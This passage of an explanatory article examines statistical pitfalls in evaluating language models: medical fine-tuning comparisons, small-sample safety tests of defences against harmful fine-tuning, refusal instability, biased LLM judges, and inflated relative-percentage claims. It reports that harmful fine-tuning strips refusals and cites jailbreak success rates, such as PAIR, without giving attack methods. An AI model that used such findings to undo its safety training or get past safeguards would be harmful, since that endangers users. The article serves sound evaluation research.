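The sizes of the declines are much more convincing. Dada and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which counted nine declining models, includes a test with 400 questions about 20 fictional patients. In one version, the researchers removed the document that contained the answer, so the correct choice was that the information was not available. Seven medical models made from Llama 3 or 3.1 scored 12.7 to 79.2 points lower than their general counterparts. Three made from Mistral-7B scored 1.0 to 45.6 points higher.

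With 400 questions, the standard error of a gap is at most about 3.5 points without pairing. It should be larger here because the questions come in groups about the same patient, but probably not large enough to explain drops of 40 points or more. Medical training seems to have made several of these models much more likely to answer when they should have declined.

The choice of comparison model may have enlarged the drop for *OpenBioLLM-8B*. Its model card lists the plain version of Llama-3-8B as its base, but Dada and colleagues compared it with the Instruct version, which Meta had also trained to follow instructions. *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025) made the same comparison on a journal's clinical case challenges, where OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% and the Instruct model scored 64.3%.

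That 34-point gap can help a hospital choose between the two models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the models were also trained on different data to follow instructions. Jeong and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with its base model and found that OpenBioLLM-8B still lost seven of 13 knowledge comparisons and won none when the prompts included no examples. It lost six when both models could answer only with a letter, so it probably did get worse.

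### Newer medical models

MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, shows a clearer gain. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B, the general model behind it, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedGemma scored 53.3% and Gemma 46.4%. MedGemma alone was right on 231 questions and Gemma alone on 144.

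The 6.8-point gap has a paired standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 9.8. Buskila asked every question three times and took the majority answer, but the answers agreed at least 99% of the time, so answer sampling had little effect. Both models used the same prompt, which might have suited MedGemma better. When Buskila added retrieved medical passages to the prompt, MedGemma still led, by 4.1 points (p = 0.005), so its lead did not depend on one exact prompt.

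The set-up still had a large effect on the scores themselves. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 64.4% for the original MedGemma 4B on the same exam set, 11 points more than Buskila measured with a version compressed to four bits per weight. That difference is larger than the gap between MedGemma and Gemma. Anyone who took Gemma's score from Buskila and MedGemma's from Google would get an apparent gain of 18 points.

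Google reports a score of 69.1% for the newer MedGemma 1.5 4B, 4.7 points higher than the original model's. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gain is about 1.9 points, so random variation in the questions alone is unlikely to explain it. But Google also updated the prompts for the new model, which may account for some of the gain.

MedGemma's advantage over Gemma may depend on whether a task requires recalled knowledge. *MedMeta* (2026) tests how well models write the conclusions of medical reviews. When the models had to rely on their training, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's (p = 0.004). When the models received source material, neither experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. The estimated differences were at most a quarter of a standard deviation, so a small advantage for either model remains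 possible.

In Jeong and colleagues' fine-tuning results, medical training helped with knowledge questions but not with questions about a supplied note. Similarly, in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), three medical model families did worse than their general counterparts at judging how well articles reported clinical trials, a task where most of the answers are in the article.

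Results in other recent comparisons vary by model and task. In *MMBU* (2026), a test of medical image understanding, the medical models MedGemma and OctoMed improved on general models in several areas, while Lingshu-32B, also a medical model, did worse in most. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat its medical version, UltraMedical, on both medical jargon tasks. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) measured how much models' answers changed when researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. On one question set, several medical models changed their answers less than their general counterparts did, but none of those differences was significant.

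Small gains also appear in a test with human raters. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) compared MamaBot-Llama, a model for maternal health advice in Africa, with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Evaluators rated answers to 100 maternal health questions. MamaBot-Llama averaged 4.38 for medical accuracy, against 4.17 for the base model (p = 0.003), and also scored higher on the other four criteria. The five results are not fully independent, because the same people rated the same answers on every criterion.

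A medical model may not be the best choice even if its gain over the base model is real. On the exam set in Google's report, MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 7.7 points lower than Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of similar size from Alibaba, which scored 76.8%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the medical models MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B clearly improved on their base models, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average in the comparison.

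## Safety gains measured on few prompts

Some of the medical tests had only 25 questions, and safety tests can be even smaller. Safety tests also have no answer key, so a person or a program has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Both problems affect a 2026 comparison of ways to keep a model safe when a customer later fine-tunes it on harmful data. Such fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

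*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing defences, Vaccine and Booster, into one called VaccineBooster. A provider applies these defences before customers get the model. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe when its internal representations are disturbed, and Booster makes the model's weights harder to shift with harmful data. The team applied each defence to Meta's Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned each protected model on 500 harmful examples, and tested it on ten harmful prompts. Before the harmful fine-tuning, all three models in the main comparison refused all ten.

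| Defence | Harm score before | Harm score after | Refusals after | Moderation score after | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 24 | 20 | 20% | 0.315 | 72.0 |
| Vaccine only | 26 | 26 | 30% | 0.411 | 69.5 |
| Booster only | 27 | 19 | 50% | 0.401 | 82.0 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 32 | 20 | 40% | 0.329 | 81.0 |

The harm score counts words linked to harm and runs from 0 to 100. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content filter and runs from 0 to 1, where lower scores are safer. The resilience score combines harm and refusals.

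The main claim is a trade-off between safer content and more refusals. VaccineBooster produced the safest content by the moderation score, with a lead over Booster that could be reported as a 21% reduction in harm, while Booster alone kept the most refusals. Akram and colleagues present this as an observed pattern, not an established effect, because they used ten prompts and one run per configuration. They also tested no undefended model, so we can't tell from the table how much any of the defences helped.

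### One configuration, two results

The last row of the table comes from the team's experiments on VaccineBooster's settings, in which they ran the default configuration a second time. The two runs differed by eight points in harm before the harmful fine-tuning and by 20 points, or two responses out of ten, in refusals after it. The three defences differed from one another by at most three points in harm before the fine-tuning and by 10 to 30 points in refusals after it.

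The team fixed no seeds, so both the training and the answers could vary between runs. If a model had a 30% chance of refusing each prompt, the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points from answer sampling alone. The two trained models may therefore have been equally likely to refuse.

The resilience score moved by nine points between the runs, although the three defences span only 12.5. Its formula is

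resilience = (50 − H₂/2) + (25 − (H₂ − H₁)/2) + R/4

where H₁ and H₂ are the harm scores before and after the harmful fine-tuning and R is the percentage of refusals after it. (Neither bracket can fall below zero.) The harm score after fine-tuning was 20 in both runs, so the first bracket didn't change. The eight extra points of harm beforehand added four points to the second run's score, and the 20 extra points of refusals added five. VaccineBooster trailed Booster by ten points in the first run and by one in the second.

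Akram and colleagues call the composite their least stable measure and don't use it to rank the defences. When independent quantities are added, their variances add too, so a sum can be noisy even if one of its parts is steady. Errors in the parts can also cancel. If the harm score beforehand had fallen by eight points instead of rising, the composite would have gained only one point.

The formula also wrongly rewards a model for looking more harmful at the start. The harm score is unreliable because it matches strings of letters without regard to meaning, so "harmless" counts as "harm". A refusal that calls a request harmful and illegal scores higher than a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words. A model's harm score can therefore fall when it stops refusing, and the composite counts this as an improvement.

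The moderation score looks steadier, differing by 0.014 between the two runs, compared with a lead of 0.086 over Booster. But two runs can agree by chance, and each score averages only ten answers. If the scores for individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard error of about 0.09, as large as the lead.

### Intervals for ten prompts

Booster's five refusals and VaccineBooster's two are not significantly different. Akram and colleagues compared them using Fisher's exact test, which doesn't assume a bell curve, and got p = 0.35. Comparing Booster's five refusals with the second run's four gave p = 1.00. Pairing the answers by prompt couldn't have made the first comparison significant. Even if Booster had refused every prompt that VaccineBooster refused, plus three more, the McNemar test would give p = 0.25.

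The team estimates that it would take about 40 prompts per defence to distinguish a refusal rate of 50% from one of 20%, and several hundred to distinguish 50% from 40%.

The ordinary 95% interval for a single rate uses a standard error calculated from the observed rate, which works badly when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. At 0 refusals out of 10, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, so the interval has no width.

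The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead. It keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts and z is 1.96.

| Refusals | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
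|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

At five refusals, the Wilson interval is slightly narrower than the ordinary one. The bottom row applies to the three defended models, which all refused every prompt before the harmful fine-tuning. Their true refusal rates could still have differed by more than 20 points.

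A test with no failures also has a simple upper limit. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n. Zero failures in 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and it takes about 300 prompts without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. (This is a one-sided limit. The exact two-sided 95% interval reaches about 3.7/n.)

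### When the ordinary formula fails

The ordinary confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions often have too few results for that approximation to be accurate.

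They checked by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly from 0% to 100%, and for each one they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

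A miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is a modest problem, but that rate is an average over all true accuracies. The formula does much worse near 0% and 100%, where safety results often fall. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts will show no failures 13% of the time, and the ordinary interval will then be 0% to 0%, which excludes the true failure rate.

The bootstrap, which Jeong and colleagues used for the medical models, also did badly in these simulations. If a model refuses all ten prompts, every resampled test also contains ten refusals.

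For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method treats every true rate as equally likely before seeing the results, then updates on them. After k successes in n trials, the possible true rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For five refusals in ten prompts, it runs from 23% to 77%, and for none in ten, from 0.2% to 28%.

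The same method can give the probability that one model is better than another. If we treat the ten-prompt results as independent, there is about a 91% chance that the Booster model has a higher true refusal rate than the VaccineBooster model from the first run. For the second run, the chance is about 67%. These probabilities depend on the starting assumption and apply to these checkpoints, not to the defences in general.

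Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons and related groups of questions. On small tests, Bayesian methods that modelled the pairing or grouping produced accurate intervals, while CLT-based intervals were too narrow.

The simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the ordinary ones. They deliberately gave no exact number of questions above which the ordinary formula is safe, because that depends on the data. On large tests the methods give nearly the same answer, so using the better ones has little downside.

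### One answer to each prompt

Akram and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model changes its decision about whether to refuse when it answers the same prompt again.

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged over the four models, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

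Some of these label changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times at temperature 0 for 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. The partial category also creates borderline cases. With all temperatures pooled, labels changed for 24.9% of prompts under three categories, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

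Larsen also calculated how often a single answer gives the wrong label for a prompt, taking as correct the most common of the prompt's 20 labels across all four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, the error rate was about 7.5%. When Larsen instead used the most common of the five labels at each temperature, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

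A single answer per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of a model's average refusal rate at that temperature. Some prompts that the model usually refuses will get a compliant answer, and some that it usually complies with will get a refusal. These errors partly cancel, so the overall refusal rate isn't necessarily wrong by 7.5 points.

Scoring each prompt by its most common label can also hide the failures that matter most. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in ten and otherwise refuses, the majority label will usually be "refusal", and five answers will all be refusals 59% of the time. Sampling more answers per prompt makes a harmful one more likely to appear, but a majority vote will usually discard it.

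Larsen's four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of prompts. Within each model, labels were less stable on prompts that the model complied with more often. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B refused only two to five of ten prompts, so its labels may have been less stable than theirs.

Retraining adds variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates that a refusal measure from a single trained model has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take three base models, and 1 point would take twelve. Few teams can train that many models for every defence they compare. *HARC* (2026) used three seeds for its own safety training method but only one for each rival method, so the variation in the rivals' scores is unknown.

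### Why more prompts do not fix a biased judge

Most safety studies use a language model to judge answers, because human labelling is expensive. Two error rates describe such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these affect the result:

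measured harm rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Even so, the expected measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 50% | 50% |
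| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

More prompts would make this comparison more misleading, because the measured rates would converge on 46% and 60% even though the true gap is zero. With 100 prompts per system, the standard error of the 14-point gap is about 7 points, so a careful reader might still suspect chance. With 10,000 prompts per system, it is 0.7 points. The gap is then 20 standard errors, and the confidence interval excludes zero.

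A judge is less harmful if its error rates are the same on both systems. It multiplies the true gap by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, a true gap of ten points would appear as six on average, and the better system would still score better. Fine-tuning makes equal error rates less likely, because it can change how a model writes as well as what it is willing to do.

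If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction

true rate = ( measured rate + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

where specificity is one minus the false positive rate. It returns 50% for both systems in the example. The error rates have to be estimated from answers that people have labelled, and in a comparison like this one, each system needs its own. The correction also magnifies noise. In the example it divides by 0.6, which makes the standard error two-thirds larger even before adding the uncertainty in the error rates themselves.

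Whether a safety gap is statistically significant can depend on the judge. Guan and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a published chart that the automated judge rated 274 of o1's answers safe and 247 of Claude's, or 87.5% and 78.9% (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the rates were 92% and 90%, and p rose to about 0.38. The judge had understated Claude's safety rate by about 11 percentage points and o1's by about 4.5.

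The 95% interval on the two-point gap runs from about −2.5 to +6.5 points. Beyer and colleagues say that larger internal tests supported the original study's overall findings.

Different judges can also disagree about the same answers. Larsen had two language models label about 35,000 answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but one counted 87.0% of all answers as refusals and the other 80.4%, a difference of 6.6 points. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers from 25 models and found discrepancies of up to 24 points, depending on the model. The discrepancy varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

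*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four models. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Having them vote didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they were almost unanimously wrong.

Those results apply only to difficult cases. To save effort, people labeled only the answers that a fifth automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that most judges would get right, so the judges' accuracy on all answers would probably be much higher. It also means we can't tell from the study how many harmful answers the fifth judge missed. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful, so a count of flagged answers could greatly overstate harm.

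### Different definitions of failure

Two safety rates can also differ because they count different things. Some studies count a prompt as a failure if the model's one answer is harmful, while others sample many answers and count a failure if any is harmful. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the expected failure rate is 1% under the first definition and 98% under the second with 392 answers per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison set an 89% rate based on that many answers against a 31% rate based on a single answer. Those two rates can't be used to judge which method was more effective.

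The choice of prompts also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another benchmark. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answers any of the other nine may be behaving as its developer intended.

Choosing a different benchmark can reverse a result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Its harm rate was well below the original model's on one set of safety prompts and above it on another.

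Studies also differ in which answers they count as harmful. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any attempt to comply, even if the information was wrong and wouldn't work. Counting only answers with useful information would give a lower rate. Akram and colleagues count refusals more crudely, by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and words such as "illegal", which can also appear in an answer that complies.

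Technical settings can also shift the rate. Beyer and colleagues ran the same safety test on one Llama model with several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the chat template and numerical precision. The measured failure rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They used 100 prompts, so chance may account for part of that range.

### Large effects on small tests

Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small tests. Testing a model's safety thoroughly can take hundreds of thousands of model calls per prompt, so larger prompt sets would slow research and exclude teams with little computing power. A small test can also detect an effect if it is large enough. They cite work that convincingly showed very high failure rates with only 50 prompts.

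The ten-prompt study can't rank the defences, but it does provide good evidence that harmful fine-tuning removed many of the refusals. The VaccineBooster model in the main comparison refused all ten prompts before the harmful fine-tuning and two afterwards. That is eight changes in one direction and none in the other, which gives p = 0.008 on the exact McNemar test. For Vaccine alone, with seven changes, p is 0.016, and for Booster, with five, it is 0.06. Errors in counting refusals are also unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 20%.

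Large effects can also hold up when researchers repeat the test. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a method that makes models safer by rescaling some of their weights. The researchers first measured its benefit with one set of generated answers, then repeated the test with five evaluation seeds on 100 prompts. The safety rate varied between seeds by up to 4.8 points, but the gain was far larger on all six models.

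*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the same contrast when it fine-tuned models on ordinary data five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harm score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, enough to reorder many published comparisons. Yet in every case fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful than its base model.

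## Relative percentages: how two answers become a 20% improvement

Developers can state a gain in percentage points or as a share of the starting value. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 10 of 200 prompts and a fine-tuned version to 8. The harm rate falls by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, but the developer can truthfully announce 20% fewer harmful answers. The table compares this result with that of models A and B, which scored 80% and 82%.

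| Answers out of 200 | First model | Second model | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 164 | +2 | 2.5% more |
| Wrong | 40 | 36 | −2 | 10% fewer |
| Harmful | 10 | 8 | −1 | 20% fewer |
| Harmless | 190 | 192 | +1 | 1.1% more |

All of these figures are correct, although the 20% comes from only two answers. Calling the second model "20% safer" is less clear, because the reader can't tell what fell or rose by 20%.

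### The interval for a ratio

A relative change has its own confidence interval. Dividing the new harm rate by the old one gives a ratio of 0.8, where 1 would mean no change. Halving and doubling are equally large changes in opposite directions, yet 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is. Taking logarithms makes them symmetrical, since ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 2 is +0.69. Statisticians therefore calculate the interval on the log scale and convert it back. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the formula is

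standard error of ln(ratio) = √( 1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m )

where one model gives a harmful answers to n prompts and the other gives b to m prompts. Here it is √(1/8 − 1/200 + 1/10 − 1/200), or 0.46. On the original scale, 1.96 standard errors become a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.464), or 2.48. Dividing 0.8 by this factor and multiplying 0.8 by it gives a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 1.99. The data therefore fit both a two-thirds reduction in harmful answers and a doubling.

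In percentage points, the interval runs from 5.1 fewer to 3.1 more. A paired comparison couldn't make the result significant either. Even if all eight of the second model's harmful answers were to prompts the first model also failed, the McNemar test would give p = 0.5. With independent samples, a tester would need about 6,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 5% to 4%.

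The precision of the ratio depends mainly on the number of harmful answers. If the models had given 10 and 8 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts each, the interval would still run from 0.32 to 2.02.

### Low starting rates

The same drop of two answers in 200 produces very different percentages, depending on the starting rate.

| Harmful answers out of 200 | Drop in points | Relative drop | 95% interval for the ratio |
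|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 98 | 1 | 2% | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 40 to 38 | 1 | 5% | 0.64 to 1.41 |
| 10 to 8 | 1 | 20% | 0.32 to 1.99 |
| 4 to 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.09 to 2.70 |

When harmful answers are rarer, the same difference in count gives a larger percentage reduction and a wider interval. A drop from two harmful answers to none would be a 100% reduction, but the interval formula would fail because it divides by zero.

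Low starting scores on other measures also turn small changes into large percentages. In *MeddeX*, Pandhare, Kundaikar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical model to summarise and answer questions about patients' reports. They list a 71.4% gain on BLEU, the word-overlap score, which rose from 0.028 to 0.048. ROUGE-L, another overlap score, rose by almost as much, from 0.136 to 0.152, but that is a gain of only 11.8%. BERTScore, which compares meanings, rose from 0.877 to 0.883, or 0.8%. These scores use different scales, so neither the percentages nor the raw changes show which ability improved most.

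A starting score near zero can produce a very large percentage gain. *Comparative Analysis of LoRA-Adapted Embedding Models for Clinical Cardiology Text Representation* (2025) reports gains of up to 1,452% in how well fine-tuned models distinguish cardiology texts. The model with that gain finished at 0.510, so it must have started at about 0.033. If it had started at half that score and still finished at 0.510, the gain would have been about 3,000%. The absolute improvement was also large, but the percentage mostly reflects how close to zero the model started.

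### The choice of comparison

The percentage also depends on which model the starting value comes from. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. With the new method, the highest rate on any dataset was 0.7%, which the paper calls a reduction of more than 95% from the fine-tuned model. The reduction would be 86% from a base model at 5%, and 30% from one at 1%.

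A company that has already fine-tuned its model needs the comparison with the fine-tuned model. One that is still deciding whether to fine-tune also needs the comparison with the base model, because it could keep using it.

### Accuracy claims recalculated

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google, 2025) describes further fine-tuning in its abstract as "reducing errors in electronic health record information retrieval by 50%". Google trained a 27-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on questions about synthetic patient records, and its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.6%. Its error rate therefore fell from 13.7% to 6.4%, a reduction of 53%, slightly more than the claimed 50%.

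The test had 4,377 questions about only 19 patients, or about 230 per patient. If the questions were all independent, the interval for the ratio of error rates would run from about 0.41 to 0.53. But with a correlation of just 0.05 between results for the same patient, the standard error would be 3.5 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 0.29 to 0.75. The improvement would still be clear, but its size would be much less certain than if the questions were independent.

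Elsewhere in the same abstract, Google reports an improvement in percentage points instead. The "10.8% improvement" over the base model on simulated consultations is a rise from 35.2% to 46.0% on 200 cases. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* also uses points for patient records, reporting a 22% improvement for a smaller model whose accuracy rose from 67.6% to 89.6%.

Other developers report the gain as a percentage of the baseline accuracy. Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, fine-tuned a Llama model to answer questions about legal contracts. Its accuracy was 79.6% with a rival way of generating training data and 82.7% with theirs, which they report as a "3.89% gain".

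| Published gain | Accuracy | Gain in points | Relative gain in accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, patient records (27B model) | 86.3% to 93.6% | 7.3 | 8% | 53% |
| 10.8%, simulated consultations | 35.2% to 46.0% | 10.8 | 31% | 17% |
| 22%, patient records (4B model) | 67.6% to 89.6% | 22.0 | 33% | 68% |
| 3.89%, legal contracts | 79.6% to 82.7% | 3.1 | 4% | 15% |

A reader who compared Google's two announcements about patient records might conclude that the earlier gain was more than twice the later one. The later gain was in fact larger by all three measures. (The newer 4B model had trained on this kind of question and its predecessor had not, which probably explains much of the gain.)

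The 3.1-point gap in the legal result is about 15 of 491 questions. Without pairing, the interval on that gap runs from about −1.8 to +8.0 points, so we can't tell from the published scores which way of generating data is better, although a paired comparison might show it. The same model's gain over its base model is much stronger evidence that the fine-tuning worked. Grari and colleagues report that gain as 18.99%, which is 13.2 points, or nearly five standard errors.

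### A safety claim recalculated

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained reasoning models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with the words "Let's think about safety first". According to the abstract, the method "reduces harmful responses by up to 90.0%" in an 8-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill. They also claim that it "blocks 83.3% of jailbreak attempts". (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.)

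The model's harm rate fell from 37.3% to 0% on one set of harmful prompts and from 36.2% to 7.7% on another, which are relative reductions of 100% and 79%. The average fell from 36.8% to 3.9%, or by 89.5%, which is close to the published figure. "Up to" apparently refers to the better of two models, since the other's average fell by 74.5%.

This gain doesn't depend on a low starting rate. The average fell by almost 33 points. For the fall from 36.2% to 7.7%, the ratio of the new rate to the old would have an interval of about 0.10 to 0.44 even if each set had contained only 100 prompts. Chance in which prompts were chosen is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although a biased judge could still distort its size.

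The jailbreak figure is easier to misread. The 83.3% is the relative fall in the average success rate of five kinds of attack, from 52.6% to 8.8%. The fine-tuned model therefore blocked about 91% of attempts, compared with about 47% for the original model. Reading 83.3% as the share of attempts blocked makes the fine-tuned model look less safe than it was.

The reduction also varied widely between attacks. The success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 95.0% to 26.3%, so about one attempt in four still worked. Another attack's rate fell only from 18.1% to 8.6%. Someone deploying the model would need to know those remaining rates as well as the average reduction.

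### A 12% reduction among 106,000 women

Very large studies can also produce uncertain relative figures when the outcome is rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast cancer screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two.

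The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 82 among 53,043 women screened with AI support (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 women screened without it (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, a 12% reduction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18 (p = 0.41), so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

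The formula for a ratio gives the same confidence interval from these counts. The interval is wide despite the size of the trial because there were only 175 interval cancers. The difference was 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one fewer per 4,700, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000.

The trial tested whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. This was a sensible aim, since AI could save radiologists' time even if it found no more cancers. The margin was 20%, so the ratio's interval had to stay below 1.20. It narrowly did, and the trial met its aim.

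Gommers and colleagues give both rates, their ratio, its confidence interval and the margin in their abstract. ecancer's news report, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), opens by stating that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. It gives the counts further down but omits the confidence interval and the p-value. It also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, based on 43 cases against 59. The confidence interval for that ratio is about 0.49 to 1.08, which also includes no change. Gommers and colleagues present the results for these smaller groups only as descriptive.

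The trial did find a significant difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Sensitivity rose by 6.7 points, or 9% in relative terms, and the share of cancers missed fell by 25%. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening, 338 compared with 262. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the group without AI, 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

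*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the trial's earlier interim analysis, cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a ratio of 1.2. The trial team could have reported this as a 20% increase in cancers found, but because p was 0.052, they presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

### When the relative figure matters more

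Relative figures can be more useful than percentage points when a model is already close to perfect. An improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy is one point, but it halves the errors. A service that answers a million questions a day would make 10,000 mistakes instead of 20,000.

The effect is larger when a task has many steps. If a model must get 50 independent steps right, raising its accuracy on each step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of finishing without an error from about 36% to about 60%. Reporting only the 1% relative gain in per-step accuracy would hide most of the improvement's value.

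Ratios are also easier to apply in new settings. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one kind of medical trial, notes that relative effects tend to vary less than absolute ones when the starting risk changes. A safety method that always halves harmful answers prevents 50 per 1,000 answers where the starting rate is 10% and 5 per 1,000 where the rate is 1%. A developer can then estimate the benefit from its own starting rate, but would still need to test whether a particular method's ratio stays the same across models and prompts.

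Halving the errors could also be luck. On 200 questions, it would mean two errors instead of four, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of error rates runs from 0.09 to 2.70, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference. An unpaired comparison would need about 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 98% to 99%.

### Reporting both effects

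Under CONSORT (2025), the general guideline for reporting randomised trials, trial teams should report the result for each group and the estimated effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For outcomes with two possible values, they should report both the absolute and the relative effect. In the safety example, that would mean reporting harmful answers to 10 of 200 prompts (5%) before and 8 of 200 (4%) after, a difference of −1 percentage point (95% CI −5.1 to +3.1) and a ratio of 0.80 (95% CI 0.32 to 1.99).

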